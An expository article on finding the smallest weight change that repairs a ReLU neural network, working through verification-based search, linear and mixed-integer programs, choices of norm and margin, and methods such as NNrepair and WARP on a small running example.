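# The smallest weight change that repairs a neural network, and how hard it is to find

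## What a repair is and what counts as the smallest one

Repairing a neural network means changing a trained network's weights, the numbers attached to its connections, so that it meets a requirement it used to break. The layers and connections stay the same. The smallest repair is the smallest weight change that meets the requirement, under whatever measure of size one picks.

An alternative is to add the faulty cases to the training data and retrain the network. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) notes that this takes days or weeks even for SqueezeNet, an image classifier with only 727,626 parameters. The original data may also be private or lost, and retraining can introduce new errors. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the faulty cases alone, is faster but often lowers accuracy on other inputs. Neither method can show that its change is the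 smallest that works.

### Networks and activation patterns

A feedforward network computes its output one layer at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through an activation function. In most work on repair, this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Output neurons usually have no activation function. In a classifier, each output neuron represents one label, and the network assigns the label whose neuron has the highest value.

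A very small network serves as the running example. It comes from Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, and has two inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs, eight weights and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)  h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ − h₂  y₂ = h₂ − h₁

At the input (3, 4), the two weighted sums are 3 − 8 = −5 and 6 − 4 = 2. The hidden values are therefore (0, 2) and the outputs (−2, 2), so the network assigns label 2. If label 1 is correct, the task is to change the eight weights so that y₁ exceeds y₂ at this input.

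At (3, 4), the neuron h₁ is off and h₂ is on. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and which are off. Wherever the pattern stays the same, the network is a linear function; around (3, 4) it is y₁ = x₂ − 2x₁ and y₂ = 2x₁ − x₂. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with one linear function per pattern, and each piece is a polytope, a region with flat faces.

Repair is awkward because the weights determine both the linear function inside each piece and where one piece ends and the next begins. In an example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, a network with one input and three hidden neurons, raising a single weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of one piece and moves its boundary from 1 to 0.5. The output at a given input therefore does not respond linearly to a change in the weights. Its rate of change shifts whenever a moving boundary puts the input in a different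 piece.

### Specifications, listed inputs and regions

A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, Refaeli and Katz (2021) write the conditions at an input x as a system of linear inequalities, A·N(x) ≤ b, where N(x) is the vector of outputs and the matrix A and vector b may differ between inputs. In the example, "y₁ is at least y₂" becomes the single row −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0. A classifier with ten labels needs nine such rows to state that one label beats the rest. The same form can express conditions on networks that are not classifiers, such as "the output lies between 3 and 5".

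A specification covers either a finite list of inputs, such as a hundred misclassified photographs, or a region, which is an infinite set of inputs described by linear inequalities, such as every point with 2.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.5 and 3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.5. A finite list can also include inputs that the network already gets right, so that a repair has to keep them right. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for language-processing transformers, does this.

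Regions arise in practice. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a recogniser of handwritten digits whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% when fog covers the images. Every point on the straight line from a clear image to its foggy version is an image with some amount of fog, so a specification over that line covers all those amounts. They also describe a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which should never advise a turn towards an intruder within a certain distance, whatever the intruder's exact position.

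A repair at listed inputs is easy to check by running the network on each one and looking at the outputs. If the repair must hold over a whole region of inputs, checking it requires a verifier, because a finite number of runs alone cannot prove that the network is correct everywhere in the region.

### What a complete verifier does

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and searches the region for an input whose output violates the condition. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the condition holds throughout the region. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always does one or the other.

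Before any repair, the example network mislabels every point in the square 2.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.5, 3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.5, so (3, 4) is not an isolated error. We can prove this by showing that y₂ leads y₁ by at least 0.1 throughout the square. There, x₁ − 2x₂ is at most −3.5, so h₁ is always off, and 2x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.5, so h₂ is always on. The lead of y₂ is therefore 2(2x₁ − x₂), which is at least 1.

On the wider square 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 4, 3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 5, h₁ is still always off, but 2x₁ − x₂ now ranges from −1 to 5, so h₂ may be on or off and the verifier has to check both cases. When h₂ is off, both outputs are zero and the lead of 0.1 is gone. This happens at the input (2, 5), which is therefore a counterexample.

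Undecided neurons like h₂ make verification hard. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, names three families of complete verifiers, which differ mainly in how they handle these neurons. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) treat "on" and "off" as the two values of a logical variable. They try combinations of these values, pass the resulting inequalities to an arithmetic procedure, and record any combination whose inequalities contradict one another so that they don't try it again.

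Verifiers of another family translate the question into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, spell out the translation. For h₂ in the wider square it reads

2x₁ − x₂ = h₂ − s, h₂ ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 5(1 − z), s ≤ z, with z either 0 or 1.

If z is 0, then s must be 0 and h₂ equals the weighted sum, which is the "on" case. If z is 1, then h₂ must be 0, which is the "off" case. The constants 5 and 1 bound how far the sum can rise above zero and fall below it. The translation needs such bounds for every neuron, and in general they exist only if the region is bounded.

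Branch-and-bound verifiers begin with quick estimates of how high and how low each neuron's value can go. If these estimates prove the specification, as they did for the smaller square, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two and estimates again, which gives tighter estimates in each half. It can split the problem by setting an undecided neuron to on in one half and off in the other, or by dividing the region.

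Whichever method a verifier uses, once it has settled whether each neuron is active or inactive, only a linear program is left, which can be solved in polynomial time. But n undecided neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is NP-complete, closing gaps in an earlier proof by Guy Katz and colleagues, and that it stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

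Verification is easier in practice than in the worst case. Developers of verifiers hold a competition every year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools competed on 3,618 problems, on networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound program that runs on graphics processors, won. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

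ACAS Xu is the benchmark closest to the repair literature. It is a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. When researchers first verified these networks, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 38 of 60 on a set of image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. It settled 123 of 200 on two small vision transformers with around 70,000 parameters each. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200, but some of these may be wrong. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, and a mistaken proof could easily pass unnoticed here because the benchmark's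 designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. The number of neurons that the estimates leave undecided is a better guide. For one benchmark in the competition, the designers rewrote networks to have more such neurons while computing the same function, which made them harder to verify. Even the largest of all these networks is far smaller than the language models in everyday use.

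### The smallest-repair problem

Write θ for the list of all weights of the network, biases included, and δ for the list of changes to them. Refaeli and Katz state the problem for a finite set S of listed inputs as follows:

minimise ‖δ‖

subject to A·N(x) ≤ b for every x in S, where N now has the weights θ + δ.

The bars stand for the chosen measure of size. For a region, the condition must hold for every x in the region instead of every x in S. Ordinary verification holds the weights constant and searches over inputs. Goldberger and colleagues observe that repair at listed inputs does the reverse, holding the inputs constant and treating the weights as unknowns. In repair over a region, both the weights and the inputs are unknowns, since one change to the weights has to work for infinitely many inputs.

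What "smallest" means in a given paper depends on which layers may change and on the network's architecture. Many methods let only one layer change, so they find the smallest change to that layer, which may not be the smallest change to the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur first convert the network into a "decoupled" one, in which one set of weights determines which neurons are on and another determines the values. Their change is provably minimal for the decoupled network, which is a different kind of network from the original.

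The conditions apply only to inputs in S, and keeping the change minimal is meant to limit its effect on other inputs. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a smaller change is less likely to disturb inputs that the network already handles acceptably. Refaeli and Katz explicitly assume that the original network is mostly correct, so its behaviour elsewhere is worth keeping. Sotoudeh and Thakur list "locality" among their requirements, meaning that the repaired network should act like the original on inputs unlike the faulty ones, and they seek the smallest change in order to reduce forgetting. The idea has some mathematical support, because the outputs of a ReLU network depend continuously on its weights, so a small enough change moves the output at any one input only slightly. But the argument is still only about likelihood, since the optimisation problem doesn't constrain the network's behaviour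 on other inputs.

### Four measures of size

Four measures are in common use. The L0 size of a change is the number of weights that move at all. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … . The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … . The L-infinity size is the largest single change. Here are three changes to the eight weights of the example network:

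| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All eight weights move by 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| Four weights move by 0.5 and two by 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.73 | 1 |

Goldberger and colleagues use the change in the last row to illustrate their definition of distance. With the signs they chose, it does not repair the network, because the outputs at (3, 4) become (−1, 1) and the network still assigns label 2.

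Which repair is smallest depends on the measure. The change to a single weight is the smallest of the three under L0 and L1, but the largest under L2 and L-infinity. L-infinity counts only the largest change to any one weight, so changing more weights doesn't increase it unless one of them moves further than that.

The choice of measure often depends on the available solver. L1 and L-infinity both fit into a linear program with a few auxiliary variables. Minimising L2 means minimising a sum of squares, which calls for quadratic programming. L0 needs a yes-or-no variable for each weight, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program.

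All of these measures remain in use. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the L1 size of the changes to the final layer's weights and biases, and *WARP* formulates the search for a minimal change as a quadratic program. Wurm's version of repair sets an L0 budget, so that at most k parameters may change and the specification must then hold over a whole region. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) derives exact formulas for the smallest change to a single layer that shifts the output by a given amount.

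### Why tools demand a margin

"The first output should win" suggests the condition y₁ > y₂, but with a strict inequality there may be no smallest repair. Suppose we may change only the example's weight from h₂ to y₁, and we change it from −1 to −1 + w. At (3, 4) the outputs are then −2 + 2w and 2, so the first wins exactly when w > 2. Changes of 2.1, 2.01 and 2.001 all work, but a change of exactly 2 produces a tie, so a repair can be arbitrarily close to 2 in size but never equal to it.

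With "at least" in place of "greater than" the difficulty disappears. The outputs vary continuously with the weights, so the changes that satisfy a set of non-strict conditions form a closed set, one that contains its own boundary. If that set has any member, it has one of least L1, L2 or L-infinity size. (L0 never has the problem, even with strict conditions, because it takes only whole-number values and these cannot creep towards a limit.)

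But y₁ ≥ y₂ allows a tie, and minimising the change tends to produce one, since it stops as soon as the condition holds. Goldberger and colleagues use this non-strict condition when they solve their example for the output layer, and the optimal change leaves both outputs at zero. Whether that counts as a repair depends on the rule for ties. Goldberger and colleagues break ties arbitrarily, while Wurm picks the label with the lower number. Wurm's rule would make the first output the winner here, but it would not help if we wanted the second.

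The usual remedy is to require a margin, a small positive number μ by which the right output must exceed the wrong one. The condition becomes y₁ ≥ y₂ + μ, which is non-strict and rules out ties. Refaeli and Katz use μ = 0.1 in their example. With that margin, the smallest repair for the single weight above is exactly 2.05, and for any margin μ it is 2 + μ/2. The smallest repair therefore depends on the margin as well as on the measure of size, so papers that use different margins report slightly different quantities.

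Software also makes strict inequalities hard to use. Gurobi, the optimisation solver that Goldberger and colleagues use for their linear programs, rejects them because they define open sets and may leave a problem without an optimal solution. The documentation of the modelling tool YALMIP adds that solvers work to a numerical tolerance, so they can't reliably distinguish a lead smaller than that tolerance from a tie.

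*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the standard language for verification queries, explains that rounding also matters for verifiers, because they often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore did not penalise a tool if its counterexample missed the output conditions by up to 0.0001 when they ran the network themselves, but they also did not let such a counterexample overturn another tool's proof. Rounding of this kind is unlikely to undo a repair whose margin is well above 0.0001.

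## Repairing one layer at listed inputs with a verifier or a linear program

If every weight of the running example may change, the formula for y₁ at the input (3, 4) contains terms such as

(1 + w₅) · ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)),

where w₁ and w₃ are unknown changes in the first layer and w₅ is an unknown change in the output layer. Unknowns multiply unknowns, and each further layer makes the products longer. Goldberger and colleagues consider this optimisation problem very hard to solve directly, so they let only one layer change. The products then disappear, and an ordinary verifier can answer the question that remains.

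### Turning repair into verification

Suppose only the first layer may change. The input stays at (3, 4), so the values entering the layer are constants, and the only unknowns are the changes to its four weights. Write w₁ and w₃ for the changes to the weights from x₁ and x₂ into h₁, and w₂ and w₄ for the changes to the weights into h₂. Then

h₁ = ReLU(3(1 + w₁) + 4(−2 + w₃)) = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5)

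h₂ = ReLU(3(2 + w₂) + 4(−1 + w₄)) = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

and, as before, y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₂ − h₁.

These formulas describe a new ReLU network whose four inputs are the weight changes w₁ to w₄. Its first-layer weights are the old input values, 3 and 4, and its biases are the old weighted sums, −5 and 2. Its output layer is the same as the original network's.

The construction works for any layer. Running the original network on the listed input up to the chosen layer gives the values that enter that layer. These values become weights in the new network, which omits the earlier layers and keeps the later ones unchanged. The new network has one input for each weight in the chosen layer, so it can have far more inputs than the original. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has five inputs but 2,500 weights between two neighbouring hidden layers.

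The verifier searches a region set by a limit on the size of the change. With an L-infinity limit of δ, each of w₁ to w₄ lies between −δ and δ, so the region is a box. An L1 limit also gives a region with flat faces, but an L2 limit gives a ball, which linear inequalities can't describe exactly. The verifier then checks the claim that y₂ exceeds y₁ for every change in the region. A counterexample is a repair within the limit, and a proof shows that no such repair exists.

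With a budget of 0.25, the sum inside h₁ lies between −6.75 and −3.25, so h₁ is off for every change within the budget. The sum inside h₂ lies between 0.25 and 3.75, so h₂ is always on. The lead of y₂ is 2h₂, which is at least 0.5, so the verifier has proved that no change of this size works. With a budget of 0.5, h₁ is still always off, but the sum inside h₂ ranges from −1.5 to 5.5, so the verifier has to consider both states of h₂. When h₂ is off, both outputs are zero, which counts as a repair if the specification accepts a tie.

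### Finding the least budget

The verifier only determines whether a repair fits a given budget. Goldberger and colleagues therefore use binary search to find the smallest budget that allows a repair. This works because a repair that fits one budget also fits every larger one.

In the example, a search between 0 and 1 tries 0.5 (yes), 0.25 (no), 0.375 (yes), 0.3125 (yes) and 0.28125 (no). Each call halves the interval that contains the smallest budget. After ten calls, the interval runs from about 0.2852 to 0.2861. The true value is 2/7, or about 0.2857, because the sum inside h₂ has to fall by 2 and a budget of δ can lower it by at most 7δ.

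The method is exact up to a tolerance. The search ends with a working change whose size is at most the upper number and a proof that no change within the lower number works. The tolerance is the difference between the two numbers, and each further call to the verifier halves it. It applies only to the size of the change, and the repair itself satisfies the specification at the listed input.

The lower number requires a complete verifier. If the verifier runs out of time on some budget, any repair it has already found is still valid, but we can no longer claim that nothing much smaller exists.

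### What a strict win costs

The repair of size 2/7 switches h₂ off and leaves both outputs at zero. If the first output must be strictly larger than the second, h₁ has to be greater than h₂, and therefore greater than zero. The sum inside h₁ starts at −5, and a budget of δ can raise it by at most 7δ, so the budget must exceed 5/7, about 0.71. Any budget above 5/7 is enough, because it can also switch h₂ off.

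The best lead that y₁ can have over y₂ rises from −4 to 0 as the budget grows to 2/7, stays at 0 until 5/7, and then rises again. Between 2/7 and 5/7, no allowed change turns h₁ on, so the best possible result is a tie, with h₂ off too. A search that accepts ties stops at 2/7, and slightly enlarging the change it finds won't turn the tie into a win. If y₁ must lead by at least 0.1, the smallest repair has size 5.05/7, or about 0.72, which is about 2.5 times the size of the repair that only ties.

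### Several listed inputs

For several listed inputs, Goldberger and colleagues build one copy of the new network per input. The copies all take the same weight changes as input, but each has its own constants. The verifier searches for a single change that satisfies the conditions on every copy.

Suppose we also list the input (2, 1), where the hidden values are (0, 3) and the network correctly assigns label 2, which it must keep. One repair for (3, 4) alone raises both weights into h₁ by 0.75 and lowers both weights into h₂ by 0.75. At (2, 1) this gives hidden values of (2.25, 0.75), so the network now wrongly assigns label 1. The second copy rules out this repair. If the weight from x₁ into h₂ instead rises by 0.25, the hidden values are (0.25, 0) at (3, 4) and (2.25, 2.75) at (2, 1), and both labels are right. The size of the change is still 0.75, and the least budget for the two inputs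 together is still just above 5/7.

The copies let the approach of Goldberger and colleagues handle any finite list of inputs, but not a region. *PRUNE* (2025), a paper on a rival method that adds small patches to a network, nevertheless describes their approach as repair of a single point.

The copies make the verifier's problem much harder, because each one adds its own ReLU neurons. Refaeli and Katz ran their experiments on a digit recogniser with six hidden layers of 20 neurons each. If the first hidden layer may change, each listed input adds 120 ReLU neurons to the problem, so a hundred inputs add 12,000. If only the last hidden layer may change, each input adds 20. If only the output layer may change, each input adds none, because no activation function follows that layer.

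### The output layer as a linear program

In the output layer of the example, the values coming in at (3, 4) are 0 and 2. The weights from h₁ multiply zero, so changing them has no effect at this input. Let a be the change to the weight from h₂ to y₁, and b the change to the weight from h₂ to y₂. Then

y₁ = 2(−1 + a)  and  y₂ = 2(1 + b),

and the condition y₁ ≥ y₂ becomes a − b ≥ 2. No ReLU is left, so there are no cases to split. To minimise the L-infinity size, one adds an unknown M and solves

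minimise M

subject to −M ≤ a ≤ M, −M ≤ b ≤ M, a − b ≥ 2.

The solution is M = 1, with a = 1 and b = −1. The full program also bounds the changes to the two weights from h₁ by M, but those changes can be zero. A linear program minimises the size of the change directly, so no binary search is needed. Each additional listed input adds constraints but no new unknowns, because all inputs share the same weight changes.

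Goldberger and colleagues write that this works for L-infinity but not for L1, because the absolute values in the L1 size prevent a linear encoding. They therefore used Marabou, a verifier that supports absolute values, for L1. They limited those runs to five listed inputs at a time, while the linear program handled a hundred.

In fact, a standard trick makes the L1 version linear too. Write each change as a difference of two non-negative numbers, a = a⁺ − a⁻ and b = b⁺ − b⁻, and solve

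minimise a⁺ + a⁻ + b⁺ + b⁻

subject to (a⁺ − a⁻) − (b⁺ − b⁻) ≥ 2, with all four numbers at least 0.

At an optimum, a⁺ and a⁻ can't both be positive, because subtracting the smaller from both would leave a unchanged and lower the total. So a⁺ + a⁻ equals |a|, and the program minimises the true L1 size. The minimum is 2, and many solutions reach it, including a = 2 with b = 0, and a = 1 with b = −1. Sotoudeh and Thakur solve linear programs of this kind for any single layer of their decoupled networks. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, by Nawas, Tao and Thakur, describes the encoding for both measures as linear and exact.

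### Which layer to change

These are the smallest repairs of the example at (3, 4), for each layer and both measures:

| Layer that may change | Measure | Tie allowed | First output must win |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | L-infinity | 2/7 | more than 5/7 |
| First | L1 | 1/2 | more than 7/4 |
| Output | L-infinity | 1 | more than 1 |
| Output | L1 | 2 | more than 2 |

In the output layer, the lead of y₁ grows linearly with the allowed weight change, so requiring a lead of 0.1 instead of a tie raises the L-infinity size of the change only from 1 to 1.025. The large jump in the first layer comes from the ReLU neurons after it.

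The first-layer repair is smaller in every row, but comparisons of size across layers depend on how the network is scaled. The values entering the first layer are 3 and 4, so changing each weight by at most δ can shift each hidden sum by up to 7δ. The values entering the output layer are 0 and 2, so the same change there can shift each output by only 2δ. If we measured the inputs in units ten times larger, (3, 4) would become (0.3, 0.4), and the network would compute the same function with first-layer weights ten times larger. The smallest first-layer repairs under L-infinity would then also be ten times larger, at 20/7 and just over 50/7, and the output-layer repairs would be the smaller ones.

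Some layers can't repair a given list. With (3, 4) and (2, 1) listed, the values entering the output layer are (0, 2) and (0, 3). Without biases, y₁ − y₂ is the same multiple of h₂ at both inputs, so it can't be positive at one and negative at the other. No output-layer change therefore gives (3, 4) label 1 and keeps (2, 1) at label 2, although a first-layer change of 0.75 does. Adjustable biases on the output neurons would remove this obstacle. If the linear program for a layer is infeasible, this proves that no change to that layer can satisfy the list.

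In a real classifier, too, the output layer may have too few weights to satisfy a long list. *WARP* notes that language classifiers often have two to five labels, and therefore only two to five rows of output weights. A classifier with more labels has more output weights to change. Nawas and colleagues used linear programs on the output layers of two vision transformers with 1,000 labels, and satisfied lists of 2,000 to 10,000 images with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. On ResNet152, an image classifier of an older design, the same method satisfied a list of 2,000 images, but test accuracy fell by 11.28 percentage points. They leave the reason for this difference to future work.

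### When any other label will do

The linear program requires us to know which label we want. Sometimes the specification only rules out the current label. Goldberger and colleagues used this kind of specification in their experiments with watermarks, which are secret inputs that a network's owner has given odd labels to prove ownership.

"Any label but 2" means that label 1 scores at least as high as label 2, or label 3 does, and so on through the other labels. Each alternative is a linear condition, but a linear program requires all its conditions to hold at once, so it can't express "or". One can solve a separate linear program for each alternative and take the smallest weight change. With ten labels and one listed input, that takes nine programs. With several inputs, every combination of new labels needs its own program, so two inputs need 81 and five need 59,049. This difficulty comes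 from the specification, so it arises under both L1 and L-infinity.

For a single listed input, the smallest change can be calculated directly. Let g be the gap between the winning score and the score of some rival label, and let v be the list of values entering the output layer. Under L-infinity, the smallest change that closes the gap moves every weight of both labels by the same amount, up or down according to the signs in v. Its size is g divided by twice the sum of the absolute values in v. Under L1, the smallest change alters only weights that multiply the largest value in v, and its size is g divided by that value. In the example, g is 4 and v is (0, 2), so the size is again 1 under L-infinity and 2 under L1.

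Both formulas are proportional to g, so the smallest change always moves the input to the runner-up label. This explains why, in Goldberger and colleagues' experiments, the smallest repair for each watermark on its own moved the input to the label with the second-highest original score. With more than one input, the smallest repair may not move each one to its runner-up, because the same weight changes have to work for all of them. Setting each new label to the runner-up in advance then leaves only one linear program to solve, but its solution may not be the smallest change.

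### How far the linear program scales

If p values enter the output layer and there are n labels, the linear program has p × n + n unknowns, and each listed input adds about n constraints. ViT-B/16, one of the vision transformers that Nawas and colleagues repaired, has 768 values entering its output layer and 1,000 labels, so its program has 769,000 unknowns and, for 700 images, about 700,000 constraints. Nawas and colleagues solved this program in 28,115 seconds, nearly eight hours, on a machine with 384 GB of memory. The machine ran out of memory with more than 700 images.

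They then wrote a smaller program that changes only the output weights of labels that occur in the list. For each image, the correct label's score must exceed the scores of the other labels in the list and the highest score the original network gave any label. The 700 images had only 14 different labels, so the program had about 10,800 unknowns, and the solver took 261 seconds. This restriction doesn't make the program smaller if the list contains every label.

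The repairs from the smaller program are correct, but they are no longer guaranteed to be the smallest for the layer. In the running example, label 1 is the only label in the list, so only the weights into y₁ may change. Since y₂ stays fixed, y₁ has to rise by the full 4, which takes an L-infinity change of 2, twice the true minimum, although the L1 size is 2 either way.

The early work used much smaller networks. Refaeli and Katz applied the method of Goldberger and colleagues to their digit recogniser, using Marabou. For one or two listed inputs, they usually found the smallest output-layer change within a minute.

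### A linear approximation for inner layers

*WARP* repairs the second-to-last layer, which has far more weights than the output layer, without using a verifier. It approximates the scores as a linear function of small weight changes and solves a quadratic program for the smallest change that should give each listed input its margin. It repeats this at the new weights until the constraints hold, then confirms the repair on the true network. Each step minimises the change only under the linear approximation, so the final change may not be the smallest that works.

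This approach can fail, as the running example shows. At (3, 4), h₁ is off, so small changes to its weights have no effect and the linear estimate reflects only h₂. The first step therefore switches h₂ off. With both neurons off, small weight changes have no effect, and the method is stuck at a tie, on the flat stretch between 2/7 and 5/7. A complete verifier avoids this because it covers the case in which h₁ is on. *WARP* measures how strongly weight changes can affect the scores and, if this is too low, first fine-tunes the layer briefly to raise it.

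### NNrepair

Another early method, *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021), uses a constraint solver but does not look for the smallest repair. It first picks out suspicious weights, a step called fault localisation, by selecting those that differ most in how much signal they carry on misclassified and correctly classified inputs. It then adds an unknown change to each of these weights, runs the network on the listed inputs to obtain formulas in the unknowns, and gives the formulas to the solver z3. It does this separately for each label, which yields one repaired network, or "expert", per label.

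In the output layer, the constraints directly require the correct label to score highest. For an inner layer, Usman and colleagues use activation patterns as a proxy. They train a decision tree to find patterns of on and off neurons that correctly classified inputs with the same label tend to share, then require each listed input to match the pattern for its label. The constraints therefore don't have to encode the later layers, so there are no cases to split.

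The worked example shows that this method can change a weight by more than the repair needs. A small network with two outputs assigns class 1 to the input (1.5, 2), where class 0 is correct. A certain neuron is usually off for inputs of class 0, but it is on for this one. The method lowers one weight into this neuron from −1.5 to −1.9, which switches the neuron off and corrects the class. Lowering the weight by about 0.32 would have been enough to switch it off. Any decrease would have corrected the class, because the original network's two outputs are exactly equal at this input and ties go to class 1. The solver returned a change that met its constraints, which required more than the correct label.

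NNrepair's guarantees depend on which layer it repairs. If z3 finds a solution for the output layer, the expert classifies every input used in the constraints correctly. For an inner layer, the solution only guarantees that these inputs match the pattern, which makes the right label likely. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) report that a pattern of this kind for the digit 2 in one digit recogniser was right on 94.66% of the test images that matched it. They also tried to prove with Marabou that every matching input is labelled 2, but the verifier ruled out only six of the nine other digits before it timed out. A proof for the original network wouldn't automatically hold for the repaired one, because the repair changes which values reach the layer.

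Combining the experts weakens the guarantees further. Some combination rules run all the experts and choose among their answers, so the result is no longer a single network with new weights. Another rule merges the experts into one network by averaging their changes to inner layers, but the average may not satisfy any one expert's constraints. Usman and colleagues say that the method provides no formal guarantees, and they judge it by test accuracy. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) also classifies NNrepair as heuristic.

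The measured gains vary widely. Usman and colleagues tested a digit recogniser that an attacker had trained to answer "7" whenever a small white square appears in the corner of the image. Repairing its output layer raised accuracy on such images from 10.38% to 55.94% and lowered accuracy on normal images by 3.11 points. On networks without a planted fault, overall accuracy rose by at most 0.2 points. For each output-layer expert, they changed only a handful of suspicious weights and started with five misclassified and five correctly classified inputs. Larger problems often had no solution.

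Later methods still start by identifying suspicious weights, but replace the solver. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) ranks a transformer's weights by suspicion, then adjusts the top ones by differential evolution, a trial-and-error search that keeps the better of many candidate changes. Across 18 sets of faults in an image classifier, this repaired 74.7% of the targeted errors on average, whereas a linear program for the output layer corrects every listed input when it succeeds.

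## Repair as a mixed-integer program

A verifier can repair an inner layer, but each run only checks whether a change within a given budget is enough. A linear program minimises the change directly, but only for the output layer. A mixed-integer program can do this for any single layer, because its binary variables can record which ReLU neurons are on.

### Encoding a neuron whose weights may change

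Take one neuron in the layer under repair and one listed input. The values v₁, …, vₚ entering the neuron are constants, and the unknowns are its weights w₁, …, wₚ and its bias b. The weighted sum s = w₁v₁ + … + wₚvₚ + b is therefore linear in the unknowns. Suppose s is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. One on/off variable φ and four inequalities then describe the neuron's value h = ReLU(s):

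h ≥ 0

h ≥ s

h ≤ s − l(1 − φ)

h ≤ uφ, with φ either 0 or 1.

Verifiers use the same kind of encoding, but with constant weights and an unknown input. When φ = 1 (the "on" case), h equals s, and when φ = 0 (the "off" case), h is 0. The constants l and u are called "big-M" coefficients because textbooks often write M for a number large enough to switch a constraint off.

All listed inputs share the same weights, but each input needs its own h and φ, since a neuron may be on for one input and off for another. In the layers after the repaired one, the weights are constants and the incoming values are unknown, so the sums are linear there too. If two layers could change, unknown weights would multiply unknown values and the constraints would no longer be linear.

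For the first layer of the running example, with a margin of 0.1, the program is

minimise δ

subject to −δ ≤ w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄ ≤ δ

h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5), h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2)

(h₁ − h₂) − (h₂ − h₁) ≥ 0.1,

where four inequalities and an on/off variable replace each ReLU. The solution is δ = 5.05/7, or about 0.72, with no binary search.

### Why the weights need bounds first

If the weight changes have no limit, the sum 3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5 can take any value, so no l and u are valid. We therefore first limit the size of each change to some number R. Interval arithmetic then finds l by adding up the smallest value each term can take, and u by adding up the largest. Here the sum inside h₁ lies between −5 − 7R and −5 + 7R. With R = 1, that is −12 to 2, and the sum inside h₂ lies between −5 and 9. The same rule gives the ranges in later layers, where the incoming values vary and the weights are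 fixed. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) computes its bounds this way.

If the limit R is too small, it excludes every repair. With R = 0.7, the sum inside h₁ is at most −0.1, so h₁ is always off and the program has no solution, although a repair of size 0.72 exists. An infeasible program proves only that no repair exists within R. When the aim is to minimise the largest change, the size of any known repair is a safe limit, because the smallest repair can't be larger. The previous section found a repair of size 0.75, so we could set R = 0.75.

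If l and u have the same sign, the neuron is always on or always off, and its φ drops out of the program.

### How loose bounds slow the solver

A solver starts by letting each φ take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is a linear program, and its optimum is a lower bound on the true one. The bound is often far too low, because a neuron with a fractional φ can have a positive value even when its sum is negative. The inequalities then allow h to be as large as u(s − l)/(u − l). For h₁ with unchanged weights, where the sum is −5 and the correct value is 0, this limit is 1 if R = 1 and 32.5 if R = 10.

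| Limit R on each change | Range of the sum inside h₁ | Lower bound on δ from the relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −10.25 to 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −12 to 2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | −75 to 65 | 0 |

The true minimum is 0.72 in every row. To close the gap, the solver branches into one subproblem with h₁ off and another with h₁ on. With h₁ off, the first output can't be the largest, so that subproblem has no solution. With h₁ on, the relaxation gives exactly 5.05/7, or about 0.72, and the search ends.

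With thousands of on/off variables, the solver may have to branch many times. It can discard a subproblem once the subproblem's lower bound exceeds the size of the best repair found so far, but it can do this less often when the bounds on the sums are loose. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) attribute the difficulty of verifying networks whose weights and activations take only two values to the weak relaxation of big-M constraints.

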